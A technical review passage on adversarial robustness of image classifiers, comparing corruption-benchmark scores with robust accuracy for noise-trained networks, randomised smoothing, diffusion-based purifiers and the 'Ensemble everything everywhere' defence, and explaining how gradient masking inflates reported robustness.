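The network trained on perturbations kept 97% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images but only 1% under attack. The attack was fairly weak, since it started from the original image and divided the permitted distance into equal steps. This weakness doesn't matter for this network, which the attack fooled almost every time, but a stronger attack might well lower the adversarially trained networks' scores.

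The results were similar for attack images made with a different network. On PGD images of this kind, the perturbation-trained network scored 0.73, the same as the ordinary network, and the adversarially trained networks scored 0.97 or 0.98.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness are independent

Laugros and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are "independent attributes". Their results support part of this, since training on perturbations did nothing against attacks. The other part, that adversarial training doesn't help against perturbations, is based on the averages, and the Gaussian noise results contradict it. All four adversarially trained networks scored higher in Gaussian noise than the ordinary network, and they avoided 53% to 79% of its loss.

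The averages stayed level because gains and losses cancelled out. Adversarial training raised the blur score from 0.78 to between 0.91 and 0.94, but lowered the contrast score from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78. Brightness, colour and translation scores also fell. The averages therefore depend on which perturbations are included. When the noise score is counted three times and the blur score four times, to match the mix in ImageNet-C, the PGD-trained network averages 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.83, so the description "independent" no longer seems accurate.

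The scores are harder to compare because they are shares of clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. The ordinary network got 83% of clean images right and therefore about 67% of noisy ones. The PGD-trained network got more noisy images right only if its clean accuracy was above about 71%.

Still, this result is more favourable to the noise test than the full ImageNet result, where two adversarially trained networks did no better in noise than ordinary ones. The noise in this experiment was probably milder relative to the task. The ordinary network kept 81% of its clean accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps only about 39% in ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise.

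### Gaussian noise as a defence

Some researchers have proposed training on noise as a defence in its own right. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) recommended adding Gaussian noise to training images so that a network would classify an image and slightly altered versions of it the same way. The main attraction was that drawing random numbers takes far less computation than crafting adversarial examples.

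Ford and colleagues tested noise training on CIFAR-10, drawing a new σ for each training image between zero and a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 0.1, the network averaged 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.9% for the adversarially trained network and 76.3% for the ordinary one. On shot noise, it reached 91.8%, nine points more than the adversarially trained network. On contrast, it averaged only 58.9%, and at the highest severity it scored 19.4%, compared with the ordinary network's 85.7%. With a maximum σ of 0.4, the overall average fell to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

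As with adversarial training, whether training on noise appears to improve robustness depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues found that a network trained on Gaussian noise had a mean corruption error of 98, barely better than the ordinary network's score, which is 100 by definition.

Noise training improved ℓp robustness under 100 steps of PGD, but Ford and colleagues call the gain moderate, and adversarial training improved it more. Ranking these two networks by their accuracy in noise therefore gives the wrong order for ℓp robustness.

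Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet batches that were half clean and half noisy, with σ = 0.5. At an ℓ∞ bound of about a quarter of 1/255, this raised robust accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, compared with 58.5% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.12, it rose from 41.1% to 49.0%.

They also trained a network against a noise generator, a second network that learns whichever pixel-by-pixel noise fools the classifier most. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change the classifier's answer rose from 39.0 to 136.7, a factor of 3.5. By the half-space formula, the nearest errors should also have moved 3.5 times further away. But robustness to the worst-case direction improved much less, and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.12 still fooled this network on 34% of the images it otherwise got right, compared with 45% for the ordinary network.

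Neither of these experiments used AutoAttack, which came out after the first of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on several measures of quality, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial robustness to below 10%. A network that keeps only 28% accuracy under weaker attacks with a perturbation size of 0.25/255 is unlikely to be an exception at 8/255.

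Networks trained on noise still make many errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise and tested it at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of test images, the network misclassified at least 0.1% of noisy copies. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of each such image lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.31 from a misclassified point, which is less than the usual limit of 0.5 for adversarial attacks.

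### High corruption scores with almost no robust accuracy

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. It reports their results on CIFAR-10-C and under a strong combination of attacks, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted aims at each wrong class in turn. Two of the training methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, are popular ways to improve corruption robustness. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, and DeepAugment passes images through an image-to-image network after perturbing its weights and activations.

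| Training | Noise corruptions | All corruptions | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.1% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| AugMix | 78.9% | 87.7% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepAugment | 87.1% | 88.1% | 3.5% | 23.6% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 91.2% | 92.0% | 2.9% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 79.4% | 76.4% | 51.7% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.1% | 82.6% | 67.1% | 79.8% |

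The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment does better than both adversarially trained networks on noise and on the full corruption suite, yet an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 reduces its accuracy to 2.9%. Nobody presented this network as an adversarial defence, but if someone masked its gradients and claimed 60% robust accuracy, its corruption scores would support that false claim.

Its robustness at small distances is real, though. At an ℓ∞ bound of 1/255, its accuracy is 62.8%, compared with 17.4% for the ordinary network. This fits the earlier calculation for linear classifiers, in which one whose nearest error was only 0.1 away still had about 91% accuracy in CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise. A network can reach that score with errors well inside the 0.5 limit.

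Corruption scores also do not rank such networks by adversarial robustness. The same paper introduces a method that searches for the most damaging corruption an image-to-image network can produce and trains the classifier on it. Adding this method to AugMix and DeepAugment left average corruption accuracy almost unchanged at 92.2%, but raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 2.9% to 18.6%.

Corruption accuracy can also change a lot while adversarial robustness stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers with an internal layer of varying width. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness was low at every width.

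### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is one way to turn accuracy in noise into a guarantee. Rusak and colleagues credit it to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who published it in 2019. The classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary network on them all and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly. If p is above one half, the vote stays correct for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

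R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This two-class bound treats all the wrong answers as votes for a single other class. If the wrong answers are split among several classes, the outcome of the vote may hold over a longer distance.

To see why it holds, suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The attacker wants p to fall as fast as possible. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, a half-space loses the most when the shift points straight at its boundary. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so after the shift the share of correct votes is at least

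Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. No region loses more than the half-space, so the limit applies to every network.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies correctly. Taking p as 0.99 gives Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 and R = 0.58. Because the copies are only a sample, a careful evaluator replaces 0.99 with a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence that limit is about 0.9865, and R becomes 0.55, still beyond the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If only 80% of the votes were correct, R would be about 0.21. With only 100 copies, even a unanimous vote can prove a radius of only 0.38 at this confidence level.

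The guarantee covers the voting classifier but not the underlying network. In the earlier example, the network makes errors inside a small ball of radius 0.05, centred 0.1 from a clean image. An attacker who faces the network alone can move the image into that ball and cause an error. The vote is unaffected because almost none of the noisy copies land there. A developer who measures p, computes R and then deploys the network without the vote therefore has no guarantee.

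R is the same expression as in the half-space formula, where it estimates the distance from a clean image to the nearest error for a single run of the network. For the vote, R is a proved lower limit on that distance. The proof uses only the network's answers, so masked gradients can't inflate the limit. Smoothing is therefore a rare case in which accuracy in noise can prove a level of adversarial robustness without any attack.

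The radius is small in practice because networks make many errors in strong noise. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the test figure was 62.2%. Increasing σ multiplies Φ⁻¹(p) by a larger number but also lowers p. Covering a typical ℓ∞ bound requires far fewer errors. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, and for the radius to reach that length at σ = 0.25, the network would have to make fewer than two errors in a trillion noisy copies.

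The vote may fail against changes larger than R. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacked smoothed classifiers with changes of up to 4/255 on the main object and 20/255 in the background. With σ = 0.25 and 100 copies per vote, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 9.6%. Raising σ to 1 increased accuracy under attack to 15.6% but reduced clean accuracy to 47.7%.

### Denoising before the vote

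The proof works for any network, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The denoiser removes the Gaussian noise from each copy, and the classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no training on noise. A better denoiser increases the share of correct votes and therefore R, but both parts must run on every copy.

The layout resembles the guided denoiser's, which failed completely against PGD. The guided denoiser cleaned each image once, without adding noise or taking a vote, so nothing limited what an attacker could do. A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise and used in the same way could easily be a false pass. With random noise and a vote added, the same denoiser and classifier have a proved radius. An evaluator therefore needs to know which procedure produced a high noise score.

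### Training on the test's corruptions

If a network was trained on noise, a high score on noisy images mainly shows that the training worked. It is very weak evidence about whether attacks are missing adversarial examples. Kireev and colleagues print such scores in grey for this reason, and Rusak and colleagues put theirs in brackets.

Kireev and colleagues point out that removing the exact corruption used in training from the benchmark is not enough, because training on one kind of noise also helps with others. Laugros and colleagues trained a network only on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and it scored 0.99 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on speckle noise, which is not among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 29% to 55%. Blurs overlap in the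 same way, so an evaluator has to hold out whole families of corruptions.

In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, adding random changes of ℓ2 length up to 2.5 to the images. This cut the average error over 19 corruptions from 51.3% to 46.3%. On the 15 corruptions that aren't noise, the error went from 46.2% to 46.4%, so the whole gain came from the four noise types. Training on a mixture of ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise cut the error on those 15 to 41.8%. Testing on kinds of corruption left out of training can therefore distinguish a network that has learned to handle one kind of change from one that copes with unfamiliar changes.

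But leaving out noise also removes the corruptions on which genuine defences gain most. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's relative corruption error rises from 1.049 on the full suite to 1.157 without the noise types. A test that omits noise to exclude noise-trained networks would therefore produce more false alarms.

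Noise works better as a test when the networks have not trained on it. Laugros and colleagues ran this comparison for a different purpose. A network trained on the nine perturbations other than Gaussian noise scored 0.83 on Gaussian noise, barely above the ordinary network's 0.81. The adversarially trained networks, which had not trained on random noise either, scored 0.91 to 0.96. The noise test therefore separated the genuine defences from the network that had only seen many corruptions.

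AugMix and DeepAugment show the limits of this remedy. Kireev and colleagues treat neither as overlapping with the benchmark, yet a network trained with both reached 91% accuracy on noisy images and had almost no robustness to an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. Direct training on noise can't explain a gain on held-out noise, but the gradients may still be masked. If a defence was trained on noisy images and still does no better on them than an undefended network, there is more reason than usual to doubt its claimed robustness.

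## Defences that clean the image with a generative model

Adversarial purification is the hardest case for the corruption test, because these defences work by removing noise. A generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like, cleans every image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Purification greatly improves results on noisy images but makes gradients very hard to compute. Several purifiers that seemed to rival adversarial training lost much of their robust accuracy once attackers had better gradients, and one lost all of it.

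### Adding noise and removing it

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, introduced a purifier called ADP. Its generative model is a score network s. Training adds Gaussian noise to a clean image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and adjusts the network to minimise

‖x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x‖²

so σ² s(x̃) becomes an estimate of the correction that would remove the noise. At test time, ADP takes a possibly attacked image x′, adds fresh Gaussian noise ε and follows the network's corrections for a few steps:

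x(0) = x′ + ε

x(t) = x(t−1) + α(t−1) · s(x(t−1))

where α is the step size. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. ADP does this ten times with different noise and averages the class probabilities.

The added noise has σ = 0.25, which gives it an L2 norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image. This is large enough to drown out an attack at 8/255, whose L2 norm is at most about 1.7. The score network then removes the noise, which is of a kind it was trained on.

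DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, uses a diffusion model instead. It mixes in the noise all at once,

x(t*) = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · ε

and removes it in many small steps, each of which runs a large network and adds a little new randomness. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a is about 0.9 and there are 100 denoising steps. On the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is like adding noise with σ of about 0.17. The amount is a compromise, since too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases the object.

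GDMP runs a similar process four times and steers the result towards the input to preserve more of the picture. DISCO uses a network that predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings, without diffusion or randomness.

### Why the gradients are costly and unreliable

An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to differentiate through every denoising step. If J(k) is the matrix of derivatives of step k and g is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, the gradient at the input is

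∇L = J(1)ᵀ · J(2)ᵀ · … · J(T)ᵀ · g

Computing this product directly requires storing the network's internal values for all T steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps in 40 GB of memory. They estimated that one experiment with 30 network calls would take almost ten days on a single high-end processor. Gradients can also vanish or explode over so many steps, and the purifier makes new random draws each time it runs. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion purifiers to these three problems.

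Attackers have used several ways around the memory problem:

- BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.
- The adjoint method solves a second differential equation backwards instead of storing the steps. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker differentiates through those.
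- Checkpointing stores only the intermediate images and recomputes everything else, which gives the full gradient but takes longer.

### Scores on corrupted images

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10-C alongside two adversarially trained networks. One used TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, and the other used RST, which adds unlabelled images to the training data.

| Defence | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
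|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89% | 42.37% | 72.74% | 86.23% | 78.83% |
| ADP, σ = 0.25 | 77.45% | 84.68% | 75.52% | 77.98% | 73.42% |
| ADP, σ = 0.1 | 76.25% | 86.88% | 68.55% | 78.88% | 73.36% |
| ADP, no added noise | 80.49% | 84.58% | 73.12% | 86.39% | 78.89% |
| TRADES | 75.63% | 77.83% | 78.37% | 74.98% | 71.88% |
| RST | 80.40% | 81.20% | 83.44% | 80.19% | 76.98% |

The standard version of ADP, with σ = 0.25, has a higher average than TRADES but a lower one than RST. It doubles the undefended classifier's accuracy on noisy images but has the same weaknesses as adversarial training. Its accuracy drops from 87.94% to 62.99% in fog and from 75.21% to 48.04% on low-contrast images, where TRADES scores 60.30% and 43.11% respectively. Anyone who had only these scores would probably mistake ADP for an adversarially trained network.

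The version without added noise has the best average of the three, but outside the noise category it is only 0.2 points better than no defence, because its score network removes noise and does not correct other corruptions. Under BPDA at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 it kept 76.87% accuracy, which is consistent with its corruption scores. But SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues had used against older defences, reduced its accuracy to 47.6%, so the BPDA result was due to gradient masking.

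Corruption scores also did not reflect how much the added noise affects accuracy under attack. Against BPDA combined with EOT at 8/255, ADP kept 70.01% accuracy at σ = 0.25, 41.06% at σ = 0.1 and 6.08% at σ = 0.05. Yoon and colleagues did not publish a corruption score for σ = 0.05, but the σ = 0.1 version did slightly better on noisy images than the σ = 0.25 version, although it was far easier to attack.

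*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) reports that putting DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier raised its average accuracy on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 from 75.56% to 81.85%. Four networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored between 81.38% and 83.90% in the same comparison. The paper gives only averages, so the noise corruptions may account for most of DiffPure's gain, as they do for ADP's.

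### Better gradients and lower robust accuracy

Lee and Kim attacked all four purifiers on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. For each purifier, the table compares their strongest result with the result of the kind of attack that earlier evaluations relied on.

| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy | Strongest attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
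| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 33.48% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 24.06% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | PGD or AutoAttack, full gradients | 0.00% |

For DiffPure, both columns use the same search method and differ only in the gradients. The quality of the surrogate also matters. When its steps were twice as large, the attack left 50.12% accuracy, and when they were five times as large, it left 62.93%. Lee and Kim also tested a variant of DiffPure with ten deterministic denoising steps, few enough to compute an exact gradient. This variant kept 70.47% accuracy against adjoint gradients and 35.96% against exact ones. Surrogate gradients left 36.41%, so they were a good substitute for exact ones.

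BPDA was even less informative. Lee and Kim ran GDMP with no steering towards the input and with two kinds of steering, and accuracy under BPDA was about 75% each time. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with the standard kind and 6.88% with the other. This last kind preserved the image best and gave the highest clean accuracy, but it also preserved the adversarial perturbation.

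BPDA works better on purifiers that blur or compress the image, for example with JPEG, because their output is close to their input. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out, so BPDA produces poor gradients for them.

JPEG compression did not improve accuracy on noisy images, and BPDA broke it, so the two tests agreed. A diffusion purifier removes noise by changing the image a great deal, and a change that large also makes BPDA fail. Both tests therefore overstate its robustness for related reasons, so a gain on noisy images adds very little support to a high robust accuracy under BPDA.

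### Why AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT

DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points more than under PGD with EOT, and ADP kept 59.53%, 26 points more. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the differences were only 2 points for DiffPure and 6 for ADP.

Lee and Kim say little about what causes the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Part of it may be that they ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100. The purifier's randomness probably matters too. AutoAttack's versions of PGD reduce their step size when the loss stops rising, but a random purifier makes the loss rise and fall by chance, so a few unlucky draws can shrink the steps too early. Consistent with this, the gap widened as Lee and Kim made the purifier add more noise.

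Gradient-free attacks did no better. Lee and Kim designed an improved purifier with 90.16% clean accuracy. Square Attack reduced its accuracy only to 89.38%, while PGD with EOT reduced it to 55.82%. Square Attack is often good at exposing masking, but it keeps or discards each random change by comparing outputs, and a random purifier makes those comparisons unreliable.

### Overstated and absent robustness

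DISCO had no robustness at 8/255. The other three purifiers had some, since they kept more accuracy than an ordinary classifier, which keeps almost none at that bound, but their earlier figures were 28 to 52 points too high. DiffPure and ADP did much better against small ℓ2 changes, keeping 79.45% and 73.32% accuracy respectively under PGD with EOT at a bound of 0.5.

ADP and DiffPure both count as false passes. Their gains on corrupted images did reflect some real robustness, since both purifiers made the classifier harder to attack, but the corruption scores overstated the improvement. ADP beat TRADES on noisy images and on the CIFAR-10-C average, yet Lee and Kim's attacks left ADP with 33% accuracy and a TRADES network with 55%.

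Purification can raise corruption scores while lowering robust accuracy. In tests by Kollovieh and colleagues, DiffPure raised the corruption scores of all four ℓ∞-trained networks by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of two other adversarially trained networks, and robust accuracy fell from 55.32% to 54.02% for one and from 69.03% to 58.24% for the other, and fell further with more noise. The networks differ between the two papers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results give reason not to treat a small corruption gain as evidence that a combined defence is stronger.

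Lee and Kim ran no corruption tests. DISCO would be the most useful purifier to test because it failed most clearly. If it improves accuracy on noisy images, it would pass the noise test despite not being robust. If it doesn't, the test would have cast doubt on it without anyone having to compute a gradient.

### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

Later work has mostly examined what the remaining accuracy consists of. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the surrogate attack did not compute the full gradient of DiffPure, but its own accuracy estimate of 45.83% was only about one percentage point lower than Lee and Kim's.

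Accuracy is much lower when the attacker is given the purifier's random numbers in advance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced this setting and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade attacks and can do little to remove adversarial changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that DiffPure keeps 16.8% accuracy in this setting. This figure estimates the accuracy that would remain without the randomness, not the accuracy in ordinary use, where attackers don't usually know the random numbers.

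Yuezhang and Wei also examined what purification does to an image. The usual explanation is that it moves an attacked image back towards the clean one. They measured the opposite on CIFAR-10. Attacked images started at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean originals and ended up 3.6 away after purification with a standard diffusion sampler. Most of this movement depends on the random draws. They then fixed the draws and purified many slightly different versions of the same image. The versions started about 1.0 from their common centre and ended about 0.24 from it. With fixed randomness, then, the purifier shrinks differences between nearby images to about a quarter, and the amount of shrinking predicts how much robustness remains. (Yuezhang and Wei call this "compression", but it has nothing to do with JPEG.)

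They attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking that EOT can't remove. Different random draws send the same image in very different directions, so the best attack for one draw works poorly on another. The average over many draws may not work well on any of them.

Whether this counts as masking is debatable. It does if a single altered image fools the classifier on most draws and the attack can't find it. If no such image exists, the randomness offers some real protection to a defender who draws new noise every time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws weakens the attack, and they concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

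A randomised defence also protects less when the attacker can try repeatedly. If an altered image fools the classifier on 20% of random draws, the attack will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues argue that testing each image once understates this risk.

### DiffBreak and its gradient corrections

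Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code of earlier attacks and found that even supposedly exact gradients were often wrong. Some errors came from small programming details, such as a widely used library rounding the time steps, which could make the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. A more basic problem was that most attacks averaged too few random draws because they processed them one at a time. DiffBreak runs them in parallel and can use up to 128.

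The most serious omission affected purifiers that steer the result towards the input. In these purifiers, the input also influences the output through the steering, which earlier code ignored. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only for steering, so ignoring the steering leaves out the only way an attacker can influence the output.

With these corrections, AutoAttack did significantly better than earlier attacks even when each image was purified only once. This suggests that AutoAttack had looked weak partly because of poor gradients, not just because of how it searches. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications caused an error, robust accuracy against norm-bounded attacks fell below 17.19%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because the attacker gets more chances under this criterion.

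They also disagree with earlier researchers about how to attack. They prove that ordinary gradient attacks on the complete system already manipulate the denoising network itself, making it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. In their experiments, the special techniques in *DiffHammer* and *DiffAttack* made attacks weaker. As a better way to deploy purification, they propose a majority vote over many purified copies, which kept partial robustness to norm-bounded attacks. (Such a vote carries no proof unless it follows a certified procedure such as randomised smoothing.)

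### Low-frequency attacks and newer purifiers

DiffBreak also includes an attack with a different threat model. The attack makes smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, without the limit of 8/255 per pixel value, and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the result looking like the original. Kassis and colleagues report that it reduces robust accuracy to about 0%, even with a majority vote. This result isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 47% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound, because the attack can make changes that the bound forbids.

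The result is consistent with earlier corruption tests of purifiers. ADP removes fine-grained noise well but does badly on fog, which also changes an image gradually across its whole area. A noise test alone would not reveal that weakness.

Newer purifiers reportedly resist both kinds of attack. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) optimise the image at test time, using a target that combines denoised versions from two or three noise levels. High noise levels supply the broad structure and low ones the details. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a model of adversarial changes from their earlier purifier, AAOpt.

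| Purifier | ℓ∞ 8/255: PGD with EOT, approximate gradients | ℓ∞ 8/255: AutoAttack with EOT, full process | Low-frequency perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25% | Not reported | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27% | 71.09% | Not reported |
| TARO-AA, two noise levels | 86.91% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

In the same comparison, adversarially trained networks kept 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so these would be remarkable results. One reason for caution is that the basic version of TARO lost 17 points of robust accuracy when the attack followed the complete optimisation instead of a one-step approximation.

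TARO-AA held up, but the evidence is still thin. Wesego and Rooshenas used only 128 images for AutoAttack and 64 for the low-frequency attack, and they ran PGD for 20 steps, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim. AutoAttack also wasn't always stronger than PGD. Another purifier, Score-Opt-O, kept 64.96% accuracy under PGD and 74.22% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples for that purifier. The version of TARO-AA with three noise levels kept 93.04% accuracy under BPDA, barely less than its clean accuracy of 93.59%. Given BPDA's record against diffusion purifiers, this small drop is probably due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence.

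Wesego and Rooshenas checked for one cause of masking. TARO's optimisation normally blocks some gradients to save computation, and removing the block lowered robust accuracy by only one or two points. A noise test would add little, because TARO's denoiser was trained to remove Gaussian noise. The purifier would probably do well on noisy images whether its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 88%, 71% or much lower.

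## The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) also adds noise to the input, but it doesn't use a generative model. It trains a classifier on noisy copies of each image and combines the predictions of many of its layers. The classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack rivalled that of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on it also produced pictures that people could recognise, which many researchers had taken as a sign of real robustness. Most of the reported robustness turned out to be gradient masking.

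### Noisy copies and layer predictions

The defence makes four copies of a 32 × 32 image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and scales them back to full size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network, usually a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet, receives the four copies as one 12-channel image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements.

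They also trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. When they attacked an ordinary network so that its final answer changed from dog to car, for example, most of the intermediate layers' classifiers still gave the right label. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on middle and late ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that an ensemble of layers would be hard to fool. But an attack aimed at one layer isn't designed to fool the others, so this experiment doesn't show how hard it is to fool many layers at once.

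### How CrossMax combines the layers

If the defence simply averaged the layers' scores, one badly fooled layer could outweigh all the others. CrossMax is a rule meant to prevent this. Let z(n, c) be the score that layer n gives to class c. CrossMax computes

a(n, c) = z(n, c) − highest score that layer n gives to any class

b(n, c) = a(n, c) − highest value of a that any layer gives to class c

Y(c) = k-th highest value of b(n, c) over all layers

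and chooses the class with the highest Y. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the last step to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid can't set the price.

Suppose there are three layers, k is 2, the image shows a dog, and an attack has fooled the late layer into a very high score for "car". Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and car in that order:

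| Layer | Scores z | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 5, 1 | −1, 0, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| Middle | 1, 6, 3 | −5, 0, −3 | −4, 0, −3 |
| Late | 2, 4, 15 | −13, −11, 0 | −12, −11, 0 |

The plain averages are 2.3 for cat, 5 for dog and 6.3 for car, so averaging would give "car". The second-highest values in the last column are −4 for cat, 0 for dog and −3 for car, so CrossMax gives "dog".

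The same arithmetic shows why CrossMax hinders gradient attacks. Two layers rank "dog" first, so its final score is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change to the image, which means its gradient is zero. A change that raises the "cat" score by half a point in every layer is progress towards an error, but the second subtraction cancels it and the final "cat" score remains −4. Lowering the early layer's "cat" score from 4 to 3 raises the final "cat" score to −3, even though that layer was the closest to making the mistake. Following the gradient can therefore lead an attack away from adversarial examples.

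Part of this was intentional. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the layer that determines a class's score to keep changing as the attacker pushes that score up, and described the result as a "cat-and-mouse" setup. In a test with ten separately trained networks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% both with no subtraction and with only the first. Adding the second, which cancels shared progress, raised it to 22%. CrossMax also changes some of the classifier's decisions, so masking may not explain the whole gain.

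### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two forms of PGD with EOT. Their strongest models combined three copies of the whole defence from separate training runs. The limit was 8/255, and none of these models had adversarial training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks |
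|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one copy | 87.1% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10, three copies | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, one copy | 65.7% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, three copies | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |

The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding a little single-step adversarial training raised the defence's best scores to 78.1% and 51.3%.

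The two right-hand columns probably differ because of the randomness. The reported figure seems to come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, and new random draws let it classify some of them correctly again. The last column seems to count an image as lost once an attack has succeeded. By that stricter count, the CIFAR-100 model falls below the leaderboard's best instead of beating it. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four points.

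RobustBench doesn't normally accept randomised defences, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran this version of AutoAttack without tuning it to their defence. EOT addressed the randomness, but the attack included nothing to counter CrossMax.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" checked for masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary mean on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, expecting robust accuracy to collapse if that step had been hiding the gradients. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, which the paper considered reassuring. But the modified rule kept the second subtraction, which still cancels attack progress shared by all layers, and the random inputs were unchanged. A better check would be to attack a version that only averages the layers and then feed the resulting images to the complete defence.

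### Recognisable gradients as evidence

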